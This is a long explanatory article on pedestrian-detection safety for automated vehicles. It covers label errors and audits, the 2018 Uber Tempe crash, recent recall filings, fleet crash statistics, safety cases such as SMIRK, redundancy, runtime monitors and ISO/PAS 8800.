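Some label errors are due to chance. Suppose 90% of annotators would recognise a certain person as a pedestrian, and the dataset includes only people who get at least 80% of the votes. With 11 independent votes, this person would be left out 9% of the time. With 33, the figure falls to 4%.

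### Measuring disagreement and bias

Experts checked a sample of the 2026 soft labels for KITTI and sorted the proposed classes into clearly right, possibly right and wrong. The average probabilities in the soft labels were 0.74, 0.42 and 0.25, respectively. These averages are in the right order, but individual values varied by 0.2 to 0.3, so a single soft label is only a rough guide. The soft labels also cover only doubt about the class. To capture doubt about an object's position, several people would have to draw its box.

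Developers can use soft labels to decide which objects to spend more time labeling. In KITTI, objects that needed 44 votes took 101 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for those that needed eleven, partly because people take longer to judge ambiguous objects. Collecting extra votes only where the first eleven votes differ saves time.

Penquitt and colleagues also tested a statistical correction for annotators' tendency to accept a suggested class, using the votes cast with and without a suggestion. The correction reduced this bias from 16.8 to 7.2 percentage points for kitchen objects, but only from 6.1 to 5.5 for the street scenes in Cityscapes. For street scenes, it may be better to hide the suggestion whenever a wrong class would be dangerous.

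*Cohen's kappa* is a common measure of agreement between two annotators that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each look at 1,000 dim shapes and call 50 of them pedestrians, but only 30 of these are the same shapes. They agree on 96% of all shapes, which sounds excellent. Since 90.5% agreement would be expected by chance, kappa is only 0.58. A high kappa does not prove that labels are right, because two annotators can follow the same bad rule.

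### Instructions that can fail a test

Bad rules cause systematic errors, so annotation instructions should be treated like other safety requirements and given testable wording. "Label all relevant pedestrians" is too vague to test, but two people could check a label against "Label every person at least 25 pixels tall with at least a fifth of the body visible, whether moving or not, including construction workers."

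Practitioners interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues recommended testing instructions on annotators, revising the instructions and comparing versions in small trials before full-scale labelling. They also advised adding pictures of difficult cases and explaining what the labels are for.

A carmaker could give 100 difficult images to annotators who have read only the instructions, and compare their labels with answers that its safety engineers agreed on beforehand. If the annotators disagree, the instructions are probably ambiguous. If they all leave out the same construction worker, the instructions are clear but wrong. The carmaker should also record which version of the instructions applied to each batch.

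These recommendations are professional opinion, and the interviews did not measure how many errors they prevent. The argument for them is that correcting one sentence in the labelling instructions before labelling starts can prevent thousands of identical errors that a reviewer would otherwise have to find one by one.

### How large does an audit have to be?

After this work, a developer still has to show how accurate the labels are. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the chance of drawing $n$ labels at random without finding an error is $(1-p)^n$. For an error rate of 0.1% and 3,000 labels, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If an audit of 3,000 randomly drawn labels finds no errors, the developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. More generally, if $n$ randomly drawn labels contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$,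 which is known as the *rule of three*.

If the auditors do find errors, they need a larger sample to support the same claim.

| Errors found | Labels needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

Auditors must choose the sample size in advance. If they keep drawing labels until the result looks good enough, they will approve bad datasets more than 5% of the time. The smallest audit, which checks 3,000 labels and allows no errors, can also reject a developer's good dataset. A dataset with a true error rate of 0.05%, comfortably within the target, would fail 78% of the time. Checking 7,800 labels and allowing up to three errors raises its chance of passing from 22% to about 45%.

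The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and that auditors recognise every error. Three thousand boxes from 100 tracks provide much less evidence than 3,000 boxes from different places. If auditors notice only half the errors, finding none in 3,000 boxes supports an upper limit of 0.2% on the error rate instead of 0.1%.

Checking existing labels cannot reveal missing ones, so auditors have to search randomly chosen images for unlabelled objects. In their 2025 experiment on KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues did this for 200 of their relabelled images. They found 377 labelled pedestrians and two who arguably lacked a label, a rate of 0.5%. With so few pedestrians, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.7%. To support a limit of 0.1%, auditors would have to find 3,000 pedestrians, all of them labelled, which would take about 1,600 similar images.

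The searchers overlook people too. The number they miss can be estimated by having two people search the same images separately. If one finds 950 pedestrians, the other finds 940, and 900 are on both lists, the estimated total is 950 × 940 / 900, or about 992. Together they found 990, so about two are still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both searchers are likely to miss the same hard-to-see people, such as someone in a dark doorway. Staged recordings, with staff walking at known positions, would test the searchers without relying on another person's search.

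### Where careful labelling pays off

The times recorded for KITTI give a rough idea of the cost. Annotators took an average of 3.5 seconds to search an image for one class. A night-time test set with 10,000 pedestrians, at 1.9 per image, would have about 5,300 images. Searching each image three times would take 15 hours, and drawing the boxes and collecting eleven votes would take another 92. Annotators' wages would come to less than €500 at the €4.50 an hour that Penquitt and colleagues paid. Dark images take longer, and expert reviews and the annotation company's overheads cost extra, but even 20 times that amount is small compared with the cost of releasing a detector that cannot detect people wearing reflective strips.

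The same treatment would take a lot of time for training data. Searching a million images three times would take about 2,900 hours for one class and about 20,000 hours for seven. Random errors also do less harm in training than in a test that has to measure an absolute miss rate. It therefore makes sense to search the test images completely, but to rely on clear instructions and ranking by confidence for the training images, with extra searches for groups that annotators tend to miss.

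Developers can also focus their label checks on people the car would have to brake for. They can choose where to look by place, for example by searching the road and pavement within the car's stopping distance, or by time of day. They must not use the labels or the detector's boxes to choose, because an overlooked person may have neither.

A dataset with a low overall error rate can still have a high error rate for a small group. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs and six of them have no label. If all the other labels are correct, only 0.06% of pedestrians lack a label, which is within the 0.1% limit, but 60% of the wheelchair users lack one. A manufacturer making a claim about wheelchair users therefore has to audit their labels separately. By the rule of three again, finding no errors among 300 wheelchair users would support a claim that their error rate is below 1%.

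## What does experience on public roads show?

Clean labels make a test more trustworthy, but even a good test only predicts what a car will do in traffic. Public roads provide another kind of evidence, because collisions can be counted without labeled sensor data. Driverless cars have now covered well over 100 million miles.

The best-documented failure is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the system's recorded data. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) lists the system's successive classifications of the woman, timed to a tenth of a second.

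### The Tempe crash, second by second

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software restarted its prediction without the object's earlier positions.

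| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
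| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the crash. Most times the system changed its classification of her, it had no earlier positions to calculate her speed from, so it assumed that she was standing still. When it kept a classification long enough to calculate her speed, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

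A correct prediction could still have prevented the crash 2.6 seconds before impact, when the system first classed the woman as a bicycle. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² every second. Within these limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking.

The class "pedestrian" never appears in the table. That class alone might not have been enough for a correct prediction, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their movement, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians. NTSB attributes the wrong prediction to a combination of the misclassification, the discarded positions and the missing goal.

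Uber had good reason to expect people in the middle of the road. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included such encounters. The board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this risk. It also counted the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as a contributing factor.

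In one sentence, the board's report says that the system never classed her as a pedestrian "because she was crossing N. Mill Avenue at a location without a crosswalk". Taken literally, this would mean that the location affected the classification too, as context has in experiments on other networks. But elsewhere the report describes the missing crossing goal as a limit on predicting paths, and says that the system could identify pedestrians. The bicycle at her side, her dark coat or the poor light could equally have caused the misclassification. Finding out whether the location mattered would have required running the same software on a person with a bicycle both at a crosswalk and in mid-road.

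The rules that assigned goals and discarded earlier positions were ordinary software, so investigators could identify them as causes and Uber could change them. No one has explained why the system's classification changed from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle.

### Perception was one cause among several

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the system's permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the wait, it sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. At Tempe, the wait began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it.

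Police measured that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of collision and needed about 21 metres to stop at that rate. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her if it had braked then, but much more slowly than the recorded 39 mph (63 km/h).

The SUV came with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

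The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time. It names the operator's inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had no separate safety department, rarely checked the videos of its operators and had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash.

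After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to account for people crossing mid-road. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. Because Uber had changed both the classification and the rules, the simulation does not show whether better perception alone would have saved her.

### Perception errors in recent official filings

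In 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance system, FSD, was operating in poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to the agency, FSD did not detect that glare or airborne particles were impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only just before the crash. In additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

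Tesla had started work on an update in June 2024, and its own analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. The regulator did not know which cars had received it. In March 2026 it advanced the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). That step means the agency has serious concerns, but it does not establish a defect.

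Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 3,871 vehicles in July 2026 because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in Phoenix in April in which vehicles did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo's remedy was new software that recognises these zones better, gives them more weight and slows the vehicle when uncertain.

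Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled the software on its 105 vehicles in the same month. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox vehicle had driven through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire, then braked hard and stopped. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox said it knew of no other such event. The software might not detect such heavy smoke, and an update made it better at doing so.

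A failure that looks like a perception error can have a different cause. In April 2026, a Waymo vehicle drove into a flooded section of road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle had detected water that might be too deep but only slowed down. More or better-labelled pictures of floods might not have helped, because the vehicle had already detected the hazard.

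### Why the filings do not mention labels

None of these filings attributes a failure to a label error or a learned shortcut, but they are a few of many public records, and others may. The investigation of Tesla mentions "labeling limitations", but these concern how the company identified crashes in its internal data, not how annotators labelled its training images.

The recall form has a field for the cause, but it is blank in the published versions of the two Waymo filings and the Zoox filing. Descriptions such as "failing to recognize the construction zone" fit several causes. Annotators may have left out cones in closed lanes, the training set may have contained too few such scenes, or the network may have learned to recognise construction from the lorries that usually accompany it. The network may also have detected the cones but given them a score just below the cut-off.

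Anyone trying to show that wrong labels were responsible would need the training images, the labels and the recordings from the road. They would have to correct the labels, retrain the network with several random seeds and replay the scene. Only the company has this material, and it may have little reason to run such a test. Zoox had an update on its vehicles 25 days after the event. If new training data fix the problem, engineers may never learn whether the old labels were wrong or there were too few examples.

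Outsiders can test for a shortcut by staging scenes, as Kidd and Spivey did with reflective clothing. Staged scenes can reveal what makes a car fail, but not whether the cause lies in the labels, the training images or the software that combines the sensor data. The lack of such causes in these filings is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

### How often driverless cars crash

Nearly all the published crash comparisons for driverless fleets concern Waymo, which has driven the most miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2026 paper on types of crashes, summarises a comparison by Kusano and colleagues (2024) over 7.1 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. In that comparison, Waymo's vehicles had an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury than human drivers, and a 55% lower rate of crashes reported to the police.

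The injury-crash rate was about 0.6 per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Over 7.14 million miles, that means about four crashes where human drivers would have had 20. If the human rate is exact and crashes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for a count of four runs from 1.1 to 10.2, which corresponds to a reduction of 49% to 95%. This rough interval ignores error in the human benchmark, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

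A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 groups of crash types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. With eight times the mileage, the random uncertainty in the overall rate should be a little over a third as large.

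Insurance claims suggest the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

| Human drivers compared with Waymo | Reduction in property damage claims | Reduction in bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
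| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of new cars with modern driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

The second row addresses the objection that comparing Waymo's new cars with old ones favors Waymo. Kusano works for Waymo, which has an interest in the result, but the company has to report its crashes to the regulator and outsiders can check the published figures. A mistake in the human benchmark could shift the estimates, but only a very large one would eliminate the fivefold difference in injury crashes.

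### The case for judging by outcomes

Someone who accepts these figures could argue that the network's inner workings hardly matter. Safety means few people get hurt, and a crash rate measures this directly. It includes rare situations that no engineer thought of, roughly as often as they occur on the road. It also reflects the performance of the tracker, the planner and the brakes, whereas a miss rate measures only the detector.

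Crash statistics also avoid much of the problem with labels, because an injury usually leads to a police report or an insurance claim even if both the annotators and the detector would have missed the injured person. Governments license human drivers without being able to trace their decisions through the brain, and doctors prescribe some medicines because trials have shown that they work, although nobody fully understands how.

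Explanations of how a network works have a weaker record. Heat maps can look convincing even when the network's weights are random, and a driving model can generate a sensible reason for its path that had little influence on it. A passenger would be right to value 50 million miles of driving with far fewer injuries above a readable explanation.

This argument is persuasive for a fleet that has driven those miles. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a new system, because the evidence arrives only after the public has borne the risk. It also depends on crashes being recorded, and crash records can have gaps, much as a dataset can have missing labels. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

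### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are the outcome that matters most and the hardest to measure. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate $r$, and deaths were independent, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one would be $e^{-rn}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{3.0}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles},$$

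which is the rule of three from label audits again. A fleet that covers this distance without a death can claim with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than the average human driver. Each death raises the mileage required.

| Claim | Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers | 0 | 275 million |
| No worse than human drivers | 1 | 435 million |
| No worse than human drivers | 2 | 578 million |
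| At least 80% fewer deaths | 0 | 1.4 billion |

Small improvements take even longer to prove. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human one, the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing that it was better. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that clear evidence could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving was not a practical way to get it.

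That conclusion still holds for a company's first vehicles. If each of Zoox's 105 vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would need 52 years to reach 275 million miles. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million by the summer. But the 275 million figure applies only if nobody has died in a crash that counts. The human death rate used to calculate it also includes motorways and country roads, where a city taxi may rarely drive.

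Injuries provide evidence much sooner than deaths do. RAND, the research organisation that published Kalra and Paddock's study, gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for 2013, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that automated cars match human drivers on this measure. A large reduction in injuries makes a similar reduction in deaths more likely but does not guarantee it, because a car could avoid hundreds of minor collisions at intersections and still fail to brake for a person on a dark, high-speed road.

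Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows how little we can learn about such events from a short history. Fifty thousand trips around an 11.2-mile loop come to 560,000 miles, or 0.2% of 275 million. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. None involved a car hitting a pedestrian. Human operators supervised these vehicles, so the record reflected their interventions as well as the software's performance.

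### Who gets hurt in the remaining crashes?

A low overall crash rate, like an average miss rate, can hide a higher risk to one group. For example, if pedestrians wearing reflective strips were involved in 1% of human drivers' injury crashes, a driverless fleet could have five times as many injury crashes with them and still have 80% fewer injury crashes overall across the same distance.

At the human rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles, this group would have about one crash over 7.14 million driverless miles, compared with 0.2 for human drivers. One crash is too few to show a pattern. Over 56.7 million miles, the group would have eight, compared with 1.6 for human drivers. That difference could be noticeable, but only if someone recorded what the pedestrians were wearing, because sorting crashes into types such as "intersection" and "single-vehicle" would not reveal it.

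Deaths in such a group are even harder to assess. If the group accounts for 1% of traffic deaths, the fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death in that group to show that it is no deadlier to them than human drivers are. Staged tests like those Kidd and Spivey ran can find the same weakness in a few nights.

### New software, places and weather

A fleet's mileage is spread over many versions of its software. Suppose a company drives 15 million miles a month and releases a new version every six weeks. Each version then covers 22.5 million miles, in which human drivers would cause about 17 reported injuries and 0.25 deaths. The company could notice a large rise in injuries within one version, but not a doubling of deaths.

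A company can defend counting some of the road experience from earlier releases if it shows which parts of the system have changed and repeats the difficult tests. Most of the system stays the same between releases, so restarting the count each time would be too strict, but counting everything would be too generous because a retrained network can miss different people while its average performance stays the same. Showing what has changed requires some knowledge of how the system works, so outcomes cannot entirely replace engineering evidence.

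Updates meant to correct a fault may also fail to do so. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of software that could let vehicles stopped for a school bus move off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. The corrected software was on all Waymo's vehicles by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the fix a year later because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. The update had not ended the problem, although longer exposure and closer attention could explain some of the later incidents.

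The freeway construction zones followed a similar course. Waymo had updated its vehicles by the end of June 2026. In November, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways after three had driven into restricted construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and one over police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while a report cited by The Machine Record gives 3,871. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

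The mileage calculation assumes that events are independent, but seven Waymo vehicles drove into closed lanes on a single day because they shared the same software. Human drivers make similar mistakes, but they do not all start making a new one at the same time. If one triggering condition can affect many vehicles at once, the calculation overstates how conclusive a fleet's record is.

Roads and people's habits, including where they cross, differ between cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* addresses the problem that insurers have to set a price before a fleet has much experience in a new city. Results from similar streets deserve some weight, but a detector that relies on crossing habits from a previous city may do worse from the first day.

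Weather can change within an hour, and the failures in the filings involved glare, smoke and floodwater. After the flood, Waymo restricted where and when its vehicles could drive. This reduces the risk, but it also means that later mileage includes less driving in floods. The 170.7 million miles driven up to December 2025 were in four metropolitan areas where it hardly ever snows, so they provide almost no evidence about how well the cars detect a pedestrian in a snowstorm.

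## How do safety cases and standards deal with opacity and label errors?

When a manufacturer decides whether to release a system, the fleet has not yet driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. The manufacturer therefore needs a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument breaks a general claim down into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test, an analysis or a record to support it.

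### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its emergency braking system is safe enough for pedestrians at night. Part of its safety case concerns the detector, which must miss no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within the car's stopping distance.

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians | Test on labelled night images | The software cannot count a missed person who has no label |
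| The test covers the conditions that matter | Separate results for lighting, distance and clothing | Engineers cannot read off the network which conditions matter, so their list may lack reflective strips |
| The training labels are fit for purpose | Instructions, annotator training, audits | Labels that follow a bad rule pass every check against that rule |
| Radar and tracking make up for the remaining misses | Tests of the whole car | All of them may fail on the same people |
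| The evidence still holds after an update | Repeated tests | Retraining can change which people the detector misses |

Missing labels affect the first claim because the true miss rate can exceed the measured one by up to the share of pedestrians without a label. If an audit can only show that this share is below 0.1%, that bound uses up the whole allowance, even if the detector found every labelled pedestrian. The carmaker could instead allow 0.05% for measured misses and 0.05% for missing labels. By the rule of three, the detector would then have to find all of 6,000 labelled pedestrians, and a thorough search would have to find another 6,000 pedestrians, all of them already labelled. Each bound would hold with 95% confidence, so both together would hold with at least 90%.

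Opacity is harder to quantify. A random sample of night-time encounters includes conditions missing from the engineers' list about as often as they occur on the road, so the average miss rate estimated from that sample accounts for them. But the average can hide a higher miss rate for a small group, and it may not hold for people in a city where the carmaker took no sample.

### SMIRK, a complete case for an almost empty road

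*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector, published with the software and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and the team stresses that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the scope to putting the network into the vehicle, and calls for 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

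SMIRK's developers kept its operational design domain as small as they could. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

Missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking, which the team calls ghost braking, shaped SMIRK's requirements. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. It must also place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.

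A further requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, each spanning half a second, the network misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. If the network had an independent 7% chance of a miss in each image, only about 96% of sequences would pass. The chance would have to fall to about 3% for 99% to pass. The requirement also exposes misses concentrated on the same people. A network that always missed the same 7% of people would meet the limit for single images but fail in 7% of sequences. However, the 1% of sequences allowed to fail could still hide consistent misses of a small group, such as people wearing reflective strips.

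Under SMIRK's strict label requirements, every pedestrian must have a correct label, and every box must contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would do so. SMIRK can meet these requirements because the simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian, and a script turns those pixels into a box. This removes the risk of a human annotator overlooking someone. A mistake in the script would affect every label in the same way, but engineers can check the script for mistakes.

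The simulator supplied eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios. The training data contain three of them, all adults. The child, the construction worker and a woman in business clothes appear only in the final verification data. Keeping the figures apart makes the verification more independent, since the network cannot succeed by remembering a figure. But the scenery is the same throughout, and three figures give the network little variety to learn from.

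Borg and colleagues also made a table that links each safety requirement to the data requirements that support it. It links the label requirements to the general duty to identify pedestrians and to the position limit, but not to the 7% limit on misses. This omission is harmless in a simulator, but anyone who adapted the case to real images would have to add the missing link, because missing labels would distort the measured miss rate.

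SMIRK's networks produce outputs without explanations, and the team gave interpretability only medium priority, below reliability. The safety case relies on requirements that others can trace, on tests and on a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images. The team checked the requirements in two formal inspections. Reviewers first read the documents separately, and the team used the overlap between their findings to estimate how much work remained. The same calculation can estimate how many pedestrians two searchers have both missed.

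The safety case was large even for this almost empty road. Borg and colleagues consider their evidence sufficient to support it, and it is a useful worked example of how the parts of a safety case fit together. It offers little guidance on human labelling errors because using a simulator eliminated them. They also warn that simulated data are particularly weak for negative examples, which show things a detector should ignore.

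### Two channels and the misses they share

A carmaker can also accept that the detector will sometimes fail and try to limit the consequences. Carmakers usually do this through *redundancy*, adding a second channel with its own sensor or network so that the car brakes if either channel detects a pedestrian.

If each channel misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, the chance that both miss the same person is 0.001 multiplied by the share of pedestrians missed by the first channel that the second also misses.

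| Share of the first channel's misses that the second also misses | Pedestrians missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent misses) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If the channels share 10% of their misses, the joint miss rate is a hundred times higher than if the misses were independent. Improving the channels also helps less. Halving both miss rates cuts the joint rate to a quarter if misses are independent, but only to half if the shared portion stays at 10%.

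Two networks of different designs can miss the same pedestrians because they were trained on the same images, which may include few people in reflective strips. Label errors can be worse, because they can spoil examples that the dataset does contain. If a labelling program fails to label anyone in reflective strips, and a carmaker trains both channels on its uncorrected output, both networks learn to treat these people as background. If 100 in every million pedestrians wear such strips, both channels miss all 100. Each also misses 900 others, and if those misses are independent, the channels have about one of them in common. The joint miss rate is therefore about 1 in 10,000.

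If the same program also labels the test set, the 100 people have no labels there either. The measured joint miss rate is then about 1 in a million, the rate the carmaker hoped for.

A different sensor does not necessarily solve this. Lidar may register the person clearly, but if the labels for the lidar data come from the camera images, the lidar network learns the camera's omissions. The second channel also needs labels from a different source, at least for testing.

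Checks on the labels can have the same weakness. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2025), describes large annotation pipelines in which networks produce the labels. Human review is slow because nobody can predict where the errors are, so another network, built from the general-purpose image models SAM and OpenCLIP, searches for them. Those models were trained on other data, which should reduce the overlap between their errors and those of the labelling networks. A developer would have to measure how much it does so for pedestrians at night.

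How the channels are combined also matters. SMIRK has both radar and a camera, but neither makes up for pedestrians the other misses. The radar first has to detect an object that the car would hit within four seconds, which at 70 km/h means within about 78 metres. The camera network then checks whether the object is a pedestrian, and SMIRK brakes only if the network classifies it as one. If each sensor missed 1 in 1,000 people independently, SMIRK would miss about 2 in 1,000. The benefit of requiring both is that a false alarm from one sensor is not enough to cause ghost braking. A carmaker that counts radar as a safeguard against missed pedestrians has to show that the radar can trigger braking without confirmation from the camera.

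Abrecht and colleagues regard sensor fusion, the combination of several sensors, as a remedy for several problems, including sensitivity to small input changes and predictions that flicker from image to image. They add that engineers can generally judge such remedies only for a particular system and must adapt them before using them in another. A shared-miss rate measured on one car is therefore weak evidence about the next model, which may have a different radar or a retrained detector.

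### Monitors that watch the network at work

A *runtime monitor* is software that checks for signs of trouble while the car is driving. It can compare two channels, test the output against simple rules or check whether the input resembles the training data. SMIRK combines the rule test and the training-data check in what Borg and colleagues call a safety cage.

SMIRK compares input images with its training data using an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the input is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. A rule engine then applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. The test data include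 spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids moving across the road, for which SMIRK must not brake.

The cage runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. If the cage classifies the image as too unfamiliar, SMIRK does not brake. This can prevent ghost braking, but it cannot correct a missed detection, and it might reject a real person who looks unusual. The choice is defensible for a system that supports a driver, who can brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot prevent ghost braking. In a driverless car, however, an unfamiliar object in the lane would be a reason to slow down.

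A monitor meant to catch a detector's misses can raise far more false alarms than justified ones, because misses are rare. Suppose the detector misses a person in 1 of every 10,000 images, and the monitor flags 90% of those images and 1% of all others. In a million images, it raises 90 justified alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every ten seconds. The car can't brake hard each time, and a driver would soon ignore the warnings. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out isolated false alarms, but not those that an odd shadow or a dirty lens causes in many consecutive images.

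A monitor that flags unusual images can overlook some missed detections. A person 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills about 0.2% of a 1920 by 1080 image, so reflective strips on that person may barely change a score computed over the whole image if the street is otherwise ordinary. Wrong labels can also hide misses from the monitor. If people in reflective strips appear in the training images without labels, the detector learns to ignore them, while the monitor treats similar images as familiar and raises no alarm. Comparing the camera with a second channel is more promising here, provided that channel was not trained on the same labels.

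### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The car industry's main document on this subject is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before a full International Standard is ready. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in the safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that are unsafe even without a fault.

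ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) sets no maximum label error rate. Its introduction explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore focuses on how to build an *assurance argument* for each project, which here means the part of a safety case that deals with the AI.

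*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which Hawkins (2025) of the University of York wrote for the British standards body BSI, sets out many of the requirements. For data, developers must

- plan the whole life of each dataset, from collection to maintenance;
- analyse which shortcomings of the data could violate a safety requirement, and why they arise;
- specify measures that prevent or mitigate those shortcomings;
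- link every requirement on the data to a safety requirement.

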